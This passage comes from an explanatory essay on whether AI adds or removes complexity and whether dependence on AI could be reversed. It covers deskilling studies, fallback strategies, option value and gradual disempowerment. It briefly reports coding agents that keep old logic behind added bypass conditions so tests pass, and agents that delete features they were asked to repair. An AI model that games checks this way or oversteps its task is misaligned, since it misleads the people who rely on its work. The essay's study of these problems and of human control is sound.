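More recent studies look at code, where failing to remove something can be a mistake. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) compared repairs by five AI systems with those of human developers. Even on tasks where all five systems passed the tests, each left in place, on average per task, 28 to 35 per cent of the code that the developers had removed. The systems usually edited the right file, but in 29 per cent of successful repairs they kept the old logic and added a condition to bypass it.

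Ebrahimi and colleagues then tested newer models on 200 tasks where the only correct change was a deletion. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded in 79 per cent. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol exactly which lines to delete, it still failed about a fifth of the time, now mostly because it removed too much or added something. Extra training on examples of deletion reduced the problem in a small model, so the cause is probably a gap in training that developers can correct.

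The problem persisted in models from autumn 2026. *RepoClean* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) restored old code that developers had deleted from 34 software projects, which made some tests fail. Agents had to find and remove it without damaging anything else. The best of seven models, GPT-6 Astra, deleted 76 per cent of the obsolete lines on average but fully repaired only 23 per cent of the programs. None of the seven was an Anthropic model.

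When three of the models were asked only to repair the program, with no mention of cleanup, they deleted 28 to 37 percentage points less of the obsolete code. GPT-6.1 Sol's share fell from 69 to 37 per cent, although it still got the same number of programs to pass their tests.

Agents may also write new code when existing code would work. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) followed agents developing a program over several rounds. They almost always found the relevant code they had written earlier, but their rate of reuse fell from 84 to 69 per cent. When new code duplicates old code, a programmer who later fixes a fault in one copy must find and fix the others.

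Under different instructions, the same kind of system can delete too readily. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, asked Claude models to review newly added features that broke a project's rules and to fix any problems. The largest model, Claude Fable 5.1, removed the feature instead of repairing it in 44 of 125 runs. The medium model did so in 31 and the small one in 13. Fable never removed the feature when Wynter gave it reports from an automatic checker that also flagged deleted files. Wynter's company sells that checker, but the result without it is still evidence that such systems don't always prefer adding.

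Current models seem to leave old code in place unless asked to remove it, and to remove too much when deletion is the easiest way to satisfy a request. A manager who wants less complexity therefore has to ask for it and check what remains, but may not think to ask if they tend to overlook removing things as an option.

### How AI could loosen an existing ratchet

Many organisations keep old software because nobody understands it well enough to replace it. The people who wrote it have retired, the documentation is missing, and other systems depend on it in ways nobody has recorded. In *'What the hell is going on?'*, Geller (2026) expects businesses to struggle to upgrade such systems as AI keeps finding flaws in them.

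AI could help with each step of replacing an old software system. It can read the program and explain in ordinary language what each part does. It can record what the old system produces from thousands of inputs and turn the results into tests. It can then write a simpler version and run it beside the old one until their outputs match, except where the organisation wants a change. Once they do, the organisation can switch the old system off.

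Hobbyists who rebuild video games have shown that the reading step can work on a large scale. A finished game consists of instructions for a processor, without most of the names and comments that made the original source code readable. Teams of volunteers used to spend years reconstructing that code, but by the autumn of 2026, hobbyists were using AI to do it.

Reconstructing a program suits AI because a computer can automatically check the result against the original. If a bank wants a simpler system that behaves differently in some respects, it can't fully check the new system this way. The reconstructed code also shows what a program does but not why. If a payment system delays certain transfers by a day, AI can find the rule, but someone still has to find out whether a law requires the delay or whether it was added for a customer who left in 1994.

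Even so, recovering lost knowledge would weaken one kind of ratchet. In the earlier public records example, the country had 3.75 years to go back, because the cost of doing so rose by 8 a year. If AI could slow that rise to 2 a year by recovering some of what staff forget, the country would have 15 years.

Better testing would also make old elements easier to change. If 50 parts depend on an element and each has a 90 per cent chance of surviving a change to it, the change will almost certainly break something. If AI finds and repairs enough problems beforehand to raise each part's chance to 99.9 per cent, all 50 will survive about 95 per cent of the time. The RepoClean results suggest that agents were not yet that reliable in late 2026, since all seven models broke something that had worked.

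Code that takes little effort to write can also be easier to throw away. *Agentic Much?* (2026) notes that coding agents delete a lot of code as well as add it. They let programmers build several versions of a solution, compare them and keep one. A programmer who can rewrite a tool in an afternoon has less reason to preserve the old one, although rapid rewriting has traditionally been associated with more defects.

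AI helps less with obstacles other than missing knowledge. It could show a government how to abolish an outdated subsidy, but the farmers who receive it would still campaign to keep it. A clear plan for a smaller army would not protect a country whose neighbours keep arming. And if an organisation replaces its old software with a system its staff cannot understand without AI, it will depend on the AI instead.

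### Telling removal from concealment

AI can also make a complicated system look simple without simplifying it. Suppose a benefits office has 400 rules and a form with 40 questions. In one reform, the office keeps the rules and introduces an AI assistant that asks applicants three questions and works out the rest from other records. In another, legislators cut the rules to 100, which shortens the form to ten questions.

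| | Before | AI assistant | Fewer rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions an applicant answers | 40 | 3 | 10 |
| Questions when the AI is unavailable | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Rules in force | 400 | 400 | 100 |
| Hours of upkeep a year, including the AI | 2,000 | 2,300 | 600 |

The assistant makes the office slightly more complex in Tainter's sense, because the office still has every rule and now also has an AI system to maintain. The assistant hides complexity from applicants, who would think it was the greater simplification. It may well be worth having, since it saves them a lot of time.

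The last three rows of the table give the most useful measurements. A count of rules, roles and connected systems shows whether any complexity has gone, as long as it includes the AI and its suppliers. Total upkeep shows whether the system has become cheaper to run or someone else is now paying, as with the software companies that leave support costs to their customers. Trying the task without the AI shows how much of the old complexity people would face again if the AI failed.

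More exact measurements are possible in software, but each can mislead when used alone. Yuan and colleagues calculated *deletion coverage*, the share of obsolete lines that an agent removed. An agent that deleted the whole program would score 100 per cent, so the measure has to be combined with tests that show the program still works. Tests alone are also insufficient, because a program can pass them even if a repair leaves the old logic in place behind an added condition, which is a small case of concealed complexity.

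People may also use the effort they save to build something more complicated. The blog essay *The Complexity Ratchet* argues that spreadsheets made complex finance so easy that the world needed many more accountants, and that Congress could hardly write laws thousands of pages long without word processors. It calls such growth irreversible but gives no evidence that people tried to reverse it and failed. It is more persuasive as a warning that a tool for managing complexity removes one reason to limit it.

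A fair test of whether AI simplifies organisations would be to follow them for several years after they use it to replace old systems, and count how many of those systems they switch off. A company that builds a simpler system but keeps the old one running as a precaution has two systems to maintain.

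## Whether dependence on AI would rule out scaling back later

A company that keeps its old system running as a precaution can return to it the same day. A country that had come to rely on AI for most of its paperwork, software and research would find going back harder. How much harder depends on what it wanted to give up, because scaling back can mean any of four things:

- stopping further growth in capability, so that developers train no stronger models and everyone keeps the ones they have
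- returning to a weaker model, perhaps because people cannot supervise the current one
- withdrawing AI from particular functions, such as marking exams, while using it elsewhere
- general withdrawal, in which people do without AI almost everywhere.

Even if a general withdrawal of AI would be ruinous, a halt to its growth need not be, because users would keep all the tools they already rely on.

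### An argument older than computers

The English writer Samuel Butler made an early version of the argument in *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter to a New Zealand newspaper in 1863. He called for every machine to be destroyed, and added that if people found this impossible, their servitude had already begun. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), a scholar warns that people who lost all their machines and the knowledge to make more would die out within six weeks, but he still thinks his country should scrap the machines it can spare. His fellow citizens agree and, after years of arguing over the cutoff, destroy everything invented in the previous 271 years.

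The mangle is a joke, but the story distinguishes giving up all machines, which would kill everyone, from giving up some of them, which only requires people to agree on where to draw the line.

Theodore Kaczynski applied the idea to intelligent machines in his 1995 manifesto. The passage became well known when Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted it in an essay for Wired (2000). Kaczynski supposed that people would let machines make more and more decisions because the machines made better ones. Eventually the decisions needed to keep society running would be too complex for people, and "turning them off would amount to suicide". He also considered the possibility that people would keep control of the machines, but that a small elite would control the most important ones. According to The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us*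 (2000), the quotation drew more attention than Joy's main concern, destructive technologies that copy themselves.

Neither writer explains step by step how dependence on AI would become permanent. A fuller version of the argument has five premises:

1. Work grows to fit what AI can handle.
2. Human skills and staffing decline, because people practise less and employers train and hire fewer of them.
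3. Organisations dismantle the methods they used before.
4. Rivals punish any company or country that withdraws alone.
5. The people who would decide to scale back lose the influence to do it.

More work, fewer skilled people and missing methods make it harder to manage without AI, but they do not obstruct a halt in growth, because a halt would not require anyone to manage without it. Rivalry or a loss of influence can obstruct any of the four kinds of scaling back, and a loss of influence would remain an obstacle even if rivals reached an agreement.

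### An office with three times the work

Suppose an office of 100 people handles 1,000 cases a day, or ten each. It adopts AI, and some years later 20 people handle 3,000 cases a day, or 150 each. If the office then loses its AI, the 20 can handle 200 cases a day at the old pace. Returning to 100 people would raise that to 1,000, a third of what the public now asks for. Handling all 3,000 without AI would take 300 people, three times the original staff.

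The growth in work does more lasting damage here than the job cuts, because if the public still sent in 1,000 cases a day, the office could restore full service by rehiring the 80 people it had let go.

The four kinds of scaling back put very different demands on this office. Suppose that a weaker model lets each person handle 75 cases a day and that withdrawing AI from one function means deciding one case in ten by hand.

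| What changes | Cases a day the 20 staff can handle | Staff needed for 3,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| AI stops improving | 3,000 | 20 |
| The office returns to a weaker model | 1,500 | 40 |
| People decide one case in ten by hand | 1,250 | 48 |
| The office gives up AI completely | 200 | 300 |

If people decide a share *x* of the cases by hand, the office needs 20 + 280*x* staff. With its old workforce of 100, it could decide about 29 per cent of cases without AI and still deal with all 3,000.

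The harm from a shortfall depends on what the extra 2,000 cases are. If applying has become so easy that people now claim for trivial things, the office can stop accepting those claims. If the extra cases come from people who now rely on the office for food or rent, turning them away could leave them worse off than if the office had never adopted AI. They would then depend on AI in the strict sense, like the valley whose population doubled after it built canals.

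### Evidence on work and skills

There is some evidence that work grows when AI makes it easier. The scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues put most of the time AI saved them back into research. Banks whose AI found more software flaws ended up with more patches than they could safely test, which may have contributed to the outages of November 2026. Based on an argument about incentives rather than measurements, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts a "self-reinforcing dependence", in which AI sets such a fast pace that people need still more AI to keep up.

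Researchers have studied the decline of skills more closely. *Deskilling* means losing an ability through lack of practice, or never acquiring it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) proposes a precise measure:

*λ = how well people do unaided after using AI − how well they would have done unaided if they had never used it*

A negative λ indicates deskilling. Researchers can't observe the second term directly, so they have to estimate it from a comparison group or from the same people's earlier results. Earlier results are a good substitute only if nothing else has changed.

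The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021 to highlight possible growths on the screen. After that, the date determined whether the clinics used AI for an examination. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from roughly three months before the change and three months after it. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) after. All 19 doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

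Something other than AI may explain the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists and carried out almost twice as many examinations as before. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that nobody reported how long the doctors spent looking, and that the average number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly. Venet Osmani, who studies clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned against blaming AI alone in comments in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

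Even with the AI switched on, doctors in the later period found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, below the earlier 28.4 per cent. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI was partly making up for skills it had weakened. But busier clinics or a different mix of patients could have lowered the later detection rates both with and without AI.

A Norwegian trial came closer to testing a retreat from AI, because the doctors stopped using it completely. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and recorded how often each doctor found a polyp at least five millimetres across.

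| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After giving up AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After the doctors stopped using it, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level. When researchers tested the Polish doctors without AI, those doctors were still using it on other days, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI altogether.

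That would be good news for anyone who wants to be able to scale back later, but the trial was too small to establish it. The margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 per cent to about 23 per cent. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

### People who learn with AI

Scaling back many years from now would depend more on whether newcomers learn the work at all. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a Python library they had not used before. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant. That half did not finish the tasks significantly faster, and they averaged 50 per cent on a later quiz taken without AI, compared with 67 per cent for the others. According to Anthropic's summary, the gap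 was widest on questions about finding errors. People need that skill both to check an AI's work and to do the work themselves.

Quiz scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. Programmers who left the coding or debugging to it averaged between 24 and 39 per cent, depending on their approach. Those who asked it to explain concepts, or studied the code it had written, averaged between 65 and 86 per cent. However, the programmers chose their own approaches, so those who scored higher may have been more able or motivated to begin with.

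In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) found a smaller effect after a single session of 10 to 15 minutes. In their second experiment, 585 people worked through fraction problems, some with an AI assistant that the researchers then removed without warning. On the last three problems, people who had used AI got 71 per cent right and the others got 77 per cent. Those who had mainly asked the AI for answers got 65 per cent, while those who had asked for hints got 76 per cent. Everyone received the same payment regardless of their score, so some of the gap may reflect less effort rather than less ability.

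An experiment with logic puzzles suggests the same. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people asked for more help when it cost them less, and that those who asked for help did worse once it was no longer available. Their later performance depended more on how much they had reasoned for themselves than on how often they had asked for help.

People can also learn from AI. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews a supervised experiment in which Contractor and Reyes gave some of 211 people an AI assistant. Those people scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on a later test without AI, and kept most of the gain a week later. The people who gained most had used the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to write text lost their gains when they no longer had it.

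Fan also describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high school students. An ordinary chatbot improved their results in practice sessions by 48 per cent but lowered their later exam scores by 17 per cent. A version that gave hints instead of solutions improved practice results even more and did not detectably lower exam scores.

Both the design of the tool and the way people use it therefore affect whether they learn. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that feedback encouraging people to reflect on their own thinking led them to hand less of it over to AI. Fan concludes that no study shows whether AI is eroding skills across a whole population. The experiments are small, and the large records of how people use AI do not include tests of what they can do without it.

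### Fewer trainees and missing methods

People learn many skills on the job, so employers can cause a shortage of skilled workers by hiring fewer beginners. Fan cites studies that found that junior hiring fell at firms that adopted AI. The effect can take years to show. An office whose 20 remaining staff are all experts in their fifties works well today, but in 15 years it may have nobody who can do the job without AI or teach it.

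Skills may even decline before AI can replace them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) calls this *anticipatory disinvestment*. A student who expects AI to read X-rays within ten years has less reason to train as a radiologist now, and a hospital has less reason to pay for the training. If AI takes longer than expected, the hospital will be short of radiologists and need AI more.

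There is little direct evidence yet that organisations are dismantling the methods AI replaces. Germany's demolished cooling towers are an example of such dismantling in another field. Most offices still have people who remember working without AI. But an organisation that has used AI from the start would have to invent a way of working without it, because it has no earlier method to return to.

### Rivals, and a dropped promise to pause

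Rivalry affects some users of AI much more than others. A bank that stops using AI may lose customers and an army may lose a war, but a court does not lose its cases to a rival court. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on close human oversight to fall behind those that let AI decide, and they expect the same of countries.

AI developers face this pressure too. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause work on more capable models if its safety measures did not keep up. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer stopped while less careful ones carried on.

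The decision is evidence that competition makes halting alone unattractive, even to a company that had promised to do so, but it does not show that a halt is impossible. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to keep going, and its argument does not apply to a halt that every leading developer joins. Developers might agree to halt together even if none of them would do so alone, like the two rival states that could both save money by cutting their armies.

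A halt in growth would therefore be easy for users and hard for developers. Withdrawing AI from exam marking would instead be hard for schools, which would have to find people to mark the exams, and easy for developers, which would lose only some of their sales.

### Losing the power to decide

The premise about influence comes from Kulveit and colleagues, who argue that governments, markets and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to function. People influence these systems openly by voting and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because states need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, but this is easy to overlook because it has never been absent. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to listen to them less, which hints at what could happen if this influence disappeared.

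Suppose most citizens of a country wanted to withdraw AI. Today they could vote for this, and strike or protest if the government ignored them. If AI did most of the work, a strike would stop very little. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, the government would depend for revenue on the firms with the most to lose from withdrawal. If AI ran the police and the army, there would be no human officers who could refuse an order to break up a protest. The country might still hold elections, but voters would have few ways to make the government act on the result.

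Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen without a sudden advance in AI or any AI system seeking power. They also think attempts to fix one part of the problem could make another part worse. For example, if a government taxed AI and gave the money to people who had lost their wages, those people would come to depend on the government at the same time as it stopped depending on them.

People might start to lose influence while they still appear to be in charge. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) points out that people will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with independent AI systems. If those teams work faster but rely heavily on the AI's judgement, important work could drift away from what people value even though a person signs off on every decision.

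The most detailed reply is *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a self-described "very rough" online post. It accepts that people may stop earning wages, but points out that some of them will still own the companies, land and computers, and can tax whatever AI earns. It also doubts that the leaders of a few powerful states and AI companies would lose control if their AI systems did what they wanted and told them the truth, and says there are few enough of these leaders to reach an agreement. It estimates that power ending up with a small group of people, or badly aligned AI causing a catastrophe, is about ten times more likely than well-aligned AI leaving everyone powerless.

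This is a good reply to the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but it offers most people little reassurance about scaling back. If a few dozen leaders kept control, they could still order society to scale back, but everyone else would have lost the means to demand it. Kaczynski described much the same outcome as his second possibility.

The post also argues that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond, with AI to help them. Slow change does give people more time, but going back can become harder in the meantime, as it did in the public records example. Waiting is safe only if the warning signs appear well before people become less able to act on them.

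The legal paper *How to Count AIs* (2026) answers more briefly that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues already allow for this, since they worry that elections could continue but have less and less effect.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) objects that the scenario leaves out conflict. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues describe trends that reinforce one another with hardly any public resistance. In practice, people who lose jobs or status often organise, and their opposition can slow or reverse a technology's spread. The parents and teachers who campaigned against AI in American schools are a small example. Jedlička does not claim that the opposition will win, and he lists lock-in among the forces that could shape the outcome.

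The premise that people will lose influence is a forecast, and nobody has yet measured such a loss. It deserves attention because companies can rehire staff and rivals can sign treaties only if people still have the power to make those things happen.

### Expensive or impossible

A choice is *expensive* if people could still carry it out by accepting some loss. It is *foreclosed* if no realistic series of steps would lead to it, or if nobody who wanted to take those steps had the power to. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies a similar standard to human influence, counting people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic means of regaining it.

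By this standard, dependence on AI does not rule out halting the growth of AI capability. The main obstacle is competition between developers and between states, which an agreement could remove. People would still give up whatever benefits stronger models would have brought, and if new problems kept arriving, as Tainter expects, they would have to deal with them without better AI.

Returning to a weaker model is often easy now. Users can usually send the same requests to a different model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Users protested, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. Some developers also publish their models for anyone to download, and people can keep using their copies as long as they have computers to run them.

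Swapping models protects people from a faulty model or an unreliable supplier, but leaves them as dependent on AI as before. Going back to a weaker model may also get harder. If programmers use a strong model to build software that a weaker one cannot maintain, they will have to simplify the software before they can switch. A bank that returned to a weaker model would find its security flaws more slowly than attackers who had kept the stronger one.

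A society can stop using AI for a particular function if enough people can still do the work. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, argues that when doctors lose a skill, the remedy is simple in principle, because they can go back to practising it. People who never had the skill need someone to teach them.

How quickly a skill can be restored can depend more on how many people are left to teach it than on the money available. Suppose an office wants 300 people who can work without AI, and each person who has the skill can train two more every year. If all 20 of its staff still have the skill, there will be 60 after one year, 180 after two and 540 after three, so the office reaches 300 in about two and a half years. If only two of the 20 still have it, reaching 300 takes about four and a half years. If none of them do, training cannot begin until somebody works out how to do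 the job again from old records.

The office would have to keep using its AI until the new staff were ready. Whether people could withdraw AI more generally therefore depends heavily on how much time they have. If the AI stopped tomorrow, 2,800 of the 3,000 daily cases would go unanswered. Over five or ten years, the office could train people, simplify its rules and turn away work that did not matter, which would be expensive but possible. AI could help plan its own withdrawal by writing manuals, teaching newcomers and identifying the cases to drop. But people who were withdrawing AI because they no longer trusted it would have to check the plan themselves.

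Even a slow general withdrawal from AI could become impossible in practice if AI, like synthetic fertiliser, came to keep people alive who could not survive without it. That was not yet the case in late 2026. Farms, hospitals and banks had all managed without generative AI a few years earlier, and most of the people who ran them then were still of working age.

People may also have good reasons not to go back. If AI finds more cancers or settles claims more fairly, people who keep it are no more trapped than a town that keeps its hospital. According to *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, refusing to hand decisions over to AI that is competent and shares people's aims could be a grave mistake. But people who prefer AI today may still want to be able to give it up later, in case it turns out to be less competent, or less aligned with their aims, than they had thought.

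## Ways of keeping a return possible, and what they cost

Keeping the ability to give up AI costs money now and may never bring a visible benefit. Economists faced a similar problem in the 1970s when they asked whether to build on wild land. A country can build on a wild valley later, but it cannot restore the wilderness once it has built. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that if people expect to learn more about what the land is worth, waiting has a value that an ordinary comparison of average outcomes leaves out. Claude Henry published the same idea that year.

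### What an unused option is worth

The OECD calls this *quasi-option value* and defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Suppose an agency has moved its work to AI and could now dismantle its old method. Keeping the old method as a fallback costs 6 in the first period. In the second period, there is a 90 per cent chance that the AI proves sound and is worth 50, and a 10 per cent chance that its errors make it worth −50. The old method is worth 20 either way.

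| | AI sound (90%) | AI unsound (10%) | Average | Average minus upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismantle the old method | 50 | −50 | 40 | 40 |
| Keep it, and find out whether the AI is sound | 50 | 20 | 47 | 41 |
| Keep it, but never find out | 50 | −50 | 40 | 34 |

Information raises the average from 40 to 47, so the quasi-option value is 7. The agency should pay the 6, even though nine times out of ten it will never use the old method. The calculation uses plain averages, so this conclusion doesn't require the agency to be unusually cautious.

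The option has this value only if people are uncertain, cannot easily reverse the step, and will learn something in time to act on it. In the last row of the table, the agency never checks its AI, so it learns nothing, keeps using the AI, and wastes the money it spends on the fallback.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck use "option value" for a related quantity, the net advantage of waiting, which is only 1 here. Fisher (1997) examined how the two ideas are related in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, and the OECD cites later work showing that they are distinct. Anyone who quotes an option value should therefore state whether they have subtracted the upkeep.

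For a fallback, the calculation comes down to a simple rule:

*value of the fallback = chance of needing it × chance that it works × loss it prevents*

In the example this is 0.1 × 1 × 70 = 7, because the old method raises the result from −50 to 20. If it had only an 80 per cent chance of working, it would be worth 5.6, less than its upkeep.

### Collingridge's dilemma

People adopting a new technology, unlike the agency, often don't know the odds. The British technology scholar David Collingridge described the resulting *dilemma of control* in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can change a technology easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". His example was the car, which was still easy to change in 1908, when nobody could foresee leaded petrol or smog.

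Collingridge did not expect better forecasts to solve this. He advised people to prefer *corrigible* decisions, whose mistakes are quick and cheap to discover, do little harm in the meantime, and are inexpensive to correct. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, point out that later writers often neglect the rest of his advice, which was for societies to keep several technical options open, manage how far other things come to depend on a technology, and prefer many small units to a few very large ones.

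In the public records example, if a trial had revealed the mistake after one year instead of three, the net gain from going back would have risen from 6 to 22. An office can apply the same advice to AI by moving one type of case at a time and checking a sample by hand before moving the next.

Collingridge admitted that flexibility is usually expensive. In *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, the philosopher Marvin Croy (1996) objects that nobody can tell early on how much flexibility is needed. If people in 1908 could not foresee air pollution, they could not estimate the cost of monitoring it either. Croy adds that the mistakes might turn out to be trivial, and that a less flexible approach may be more reasonable when a problem is urgent. He makes the milder recommendation that some of the alternatives under development should be easy to correct.

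His objection refutes the rule that people should always choose the most corrigible path. But people can decide on a particular fallback without a full forecast. The agency's fallback is worth having if the chance of unsound AI is above 6/70, or about 8.6 per cent, so officials who put the chance between 15 and 40 per cent can decide without settling on a number. AI in 2026 is also better known than the car was in 1908. Croy makes a similar point about the electric car of 1990, whose effects people could predict much better because they already knew about cars.

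### Sextants, cash and paper

The most direct way to keep a skill is to make people practise it. In the late 1990s the US Naval Academy dropped its course in celestial navigation, which is finding a ship's position from the sun and stars, because satellite navigation was easier and far more precise. It began teaching the basics again in 2015, out of concern that an enemy could jam or hack the satellite system. A navigator with a sextant, a clock and printed tables needs no signal, so the method still works during such an attack. It is accurate to a mile or two, which is enough for crossing an ocean but not for guiding a missile.

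The Navy's return to celestial navigation was easy partly because the gap lasted less than 20 years. The US Merchant Marine Academy had also kept teaching the subject, which its graduates need for their licences, so the country still had teachers.

Cash is harder to preserve because people have to keep notes at home, shops have to accept them and banks have to supply them, all at the same time. Sweden has required its largest banks to provide cash services since 2021, and Norway strengthened customers' right to pay in cash in shops in 2024. The Dutch central bank advises households to keep €70 for each adult and €30 for each child, enough for about three days.

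A blackout in April 2025 tested cash as a fallback in Spain and Portugal, disabling card terminals across most of both countries. Many cash machines also failed because they need electricity, so cash worked best for people who already had some.

Hospitals face a harsher test, because criminals regularly shut down their computers and demand a ransom. When this happened to Ireland's health service in May 2021, staff went back to pen and paper, and restoring all the servers took until September. Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay found in *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023) that American hospitals treated roughly a fifth fewer patients in the first week of such an attack. Among patients who were already in hospital when an attack began and were covered by Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, deaths rose from about 3 in 100 to 4 in 100.

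These hospitals stayed open by using paper, but their patients were less safe than before. Some of the extra deaths may have come from losing scanners and laboratory results, which practice with paper could not replace. A planned drill, like the disconnections Winner suggested, can show before an attack which tasks staff could manage on paper and which need a different backup.

### Exit plans and AI

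A bank can lose a technology because its supplier fails, raises prices or lets the service deteriorate. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to prepare for this. They must keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. For any service that supports a critical or important function, they also need an exit plan that identifies alternatives and explains how the firm would move its data and work to another supplier or back in-house without disrupting customers. Firms must test these plans and periodically review them. In November 2025, EU supervisors named 19 suppliers as critical to the financial system, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, and they are now under direct EU oversight.

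DORA's definition of a technology service is broad enough to cover an AI model that a bank rents, so a bank that uses one for a critical function needs a plan for leaving its supplier. But the plan can be to switch to another company's model. This does not reduce the bank's dependence on AI, and it may not help in an outage if both models run in the same data centres.

The EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, be able to override or stop it. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, though the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them. Being able to stop a system is of limited use to an employer whose staff can no longer do the work without it. To preserve the ability to go back, a rule would also have to require some unaided practice, as pilots' and sailors' licences do.

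### Tainter's seven strategies

Each of these measures adds one thing so that people can do without another. In his 2006 paper, Tainter lists seven general strategies for coping with complexity, which people can combine. He suggests that some seem to help in the long run, while others may help at first and do damage later.

| Strategy | How it works | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|
| Be aware | Managers learn how complexity builds up and what it costs over time | Long-term |
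| Don't solve the problem | The US Congress stopped funding the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator, as its costs rose | Short-term |
| Accept the cost and pay it | Governments raise taxes and businesses raise prices | Short-term |
| Find subsidies | European states drew on foreign lands, then on fossil fuels | Long-term |
| Shift or defer the cost | Roman emperors debased the coinage | Short-term |
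| Connect costs and benefits | Those who decide on an addition get accurate information about its cost to others | Long-term |
| Recalibrate or revolutionise the activity | Steam engines pumped water out of coal mines, which made coal cheaper and more steam engines affordable | Long-term |

Tainter considers awareness essential to any long-term effort, but he thinks every solution is temporary because industrial societies keep generating complexity. In his view, success consists largely of "staying in the game".

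None of Tainter's seven strategies is to remove something that already exists, although leaving a problem unsolved avoids an addition and a revolution in methods may make an old system obsolete. The omission is odd because the same paper describes how Byzantium survived by simplifying. It resembles the habit that Adams and her colleagues found in their experiments.

One of his examples of a successful revolution also shows why fallbacks matter. From the 1970s the American military came to rely on satellites, sensors and software, which let it hit targets with fewer weapons and saved money. The Navy's sextants are meant as a fallback for navigation if the satellites fail.

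### Simplification from below

Girard and colleagues propose that users lead the dismantling of technology. They consider large technical systems too big for anyone to redirect from the top, so they look to associations, towns and networks of people who know one another. A group would first map its *attachments*, meaning what its members care about in a technology and what they need it for. The members would then decide together what to give up, and find other ways of meeting those needs before giving it up.

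Girard and colleagues cite the computer scientist Bill Tomlinson, who observed that people adopt a technology without knowing all its benefits but abandon it knowing exactly what they will lose. Mapping people's attachments to a technology before abandoning it makes the gains from leaving as concrete as the losses. Sri Lanka's government might have learned from such a map that its farmers had no other source of nitrogen.

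Deciding together also helps overcome network effects, because a club or a school can organise enough people to leave a messaging system at the same time.

The method is still a proposal, and Girard and colleagues' examples don't test it. These include a magazine's solar-powered website and StreetNet, a wireless network that Cubans built because their government restricted internet access. Both show that people can run their own small systems, but the Cubans were not giving up a service they depended on. Small groups also have little power over competition between companies or states. To reach beyond single towns, Girard and colleagues favour *cosmolocalism*, in which communities share designs worldwide and make things locally, but this relies on the kind of global network they hope to shrink.

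### Limits on capability before people depend on it

The developers themselves took up the question in late 2026. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a common measure of progress for shared safety standards. *Perplexity* measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, before developers refine it. It comes from the *loss*, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each word or part of a word that actually came next:

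*perplexity = e^loss*

A model that gives every correct word a chance of one in ten has a loss of 2.30 and a perplexity of 10. If it improves to one in eight, the loss falls to 2.08 and the perplexity to 8.

Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that developers agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

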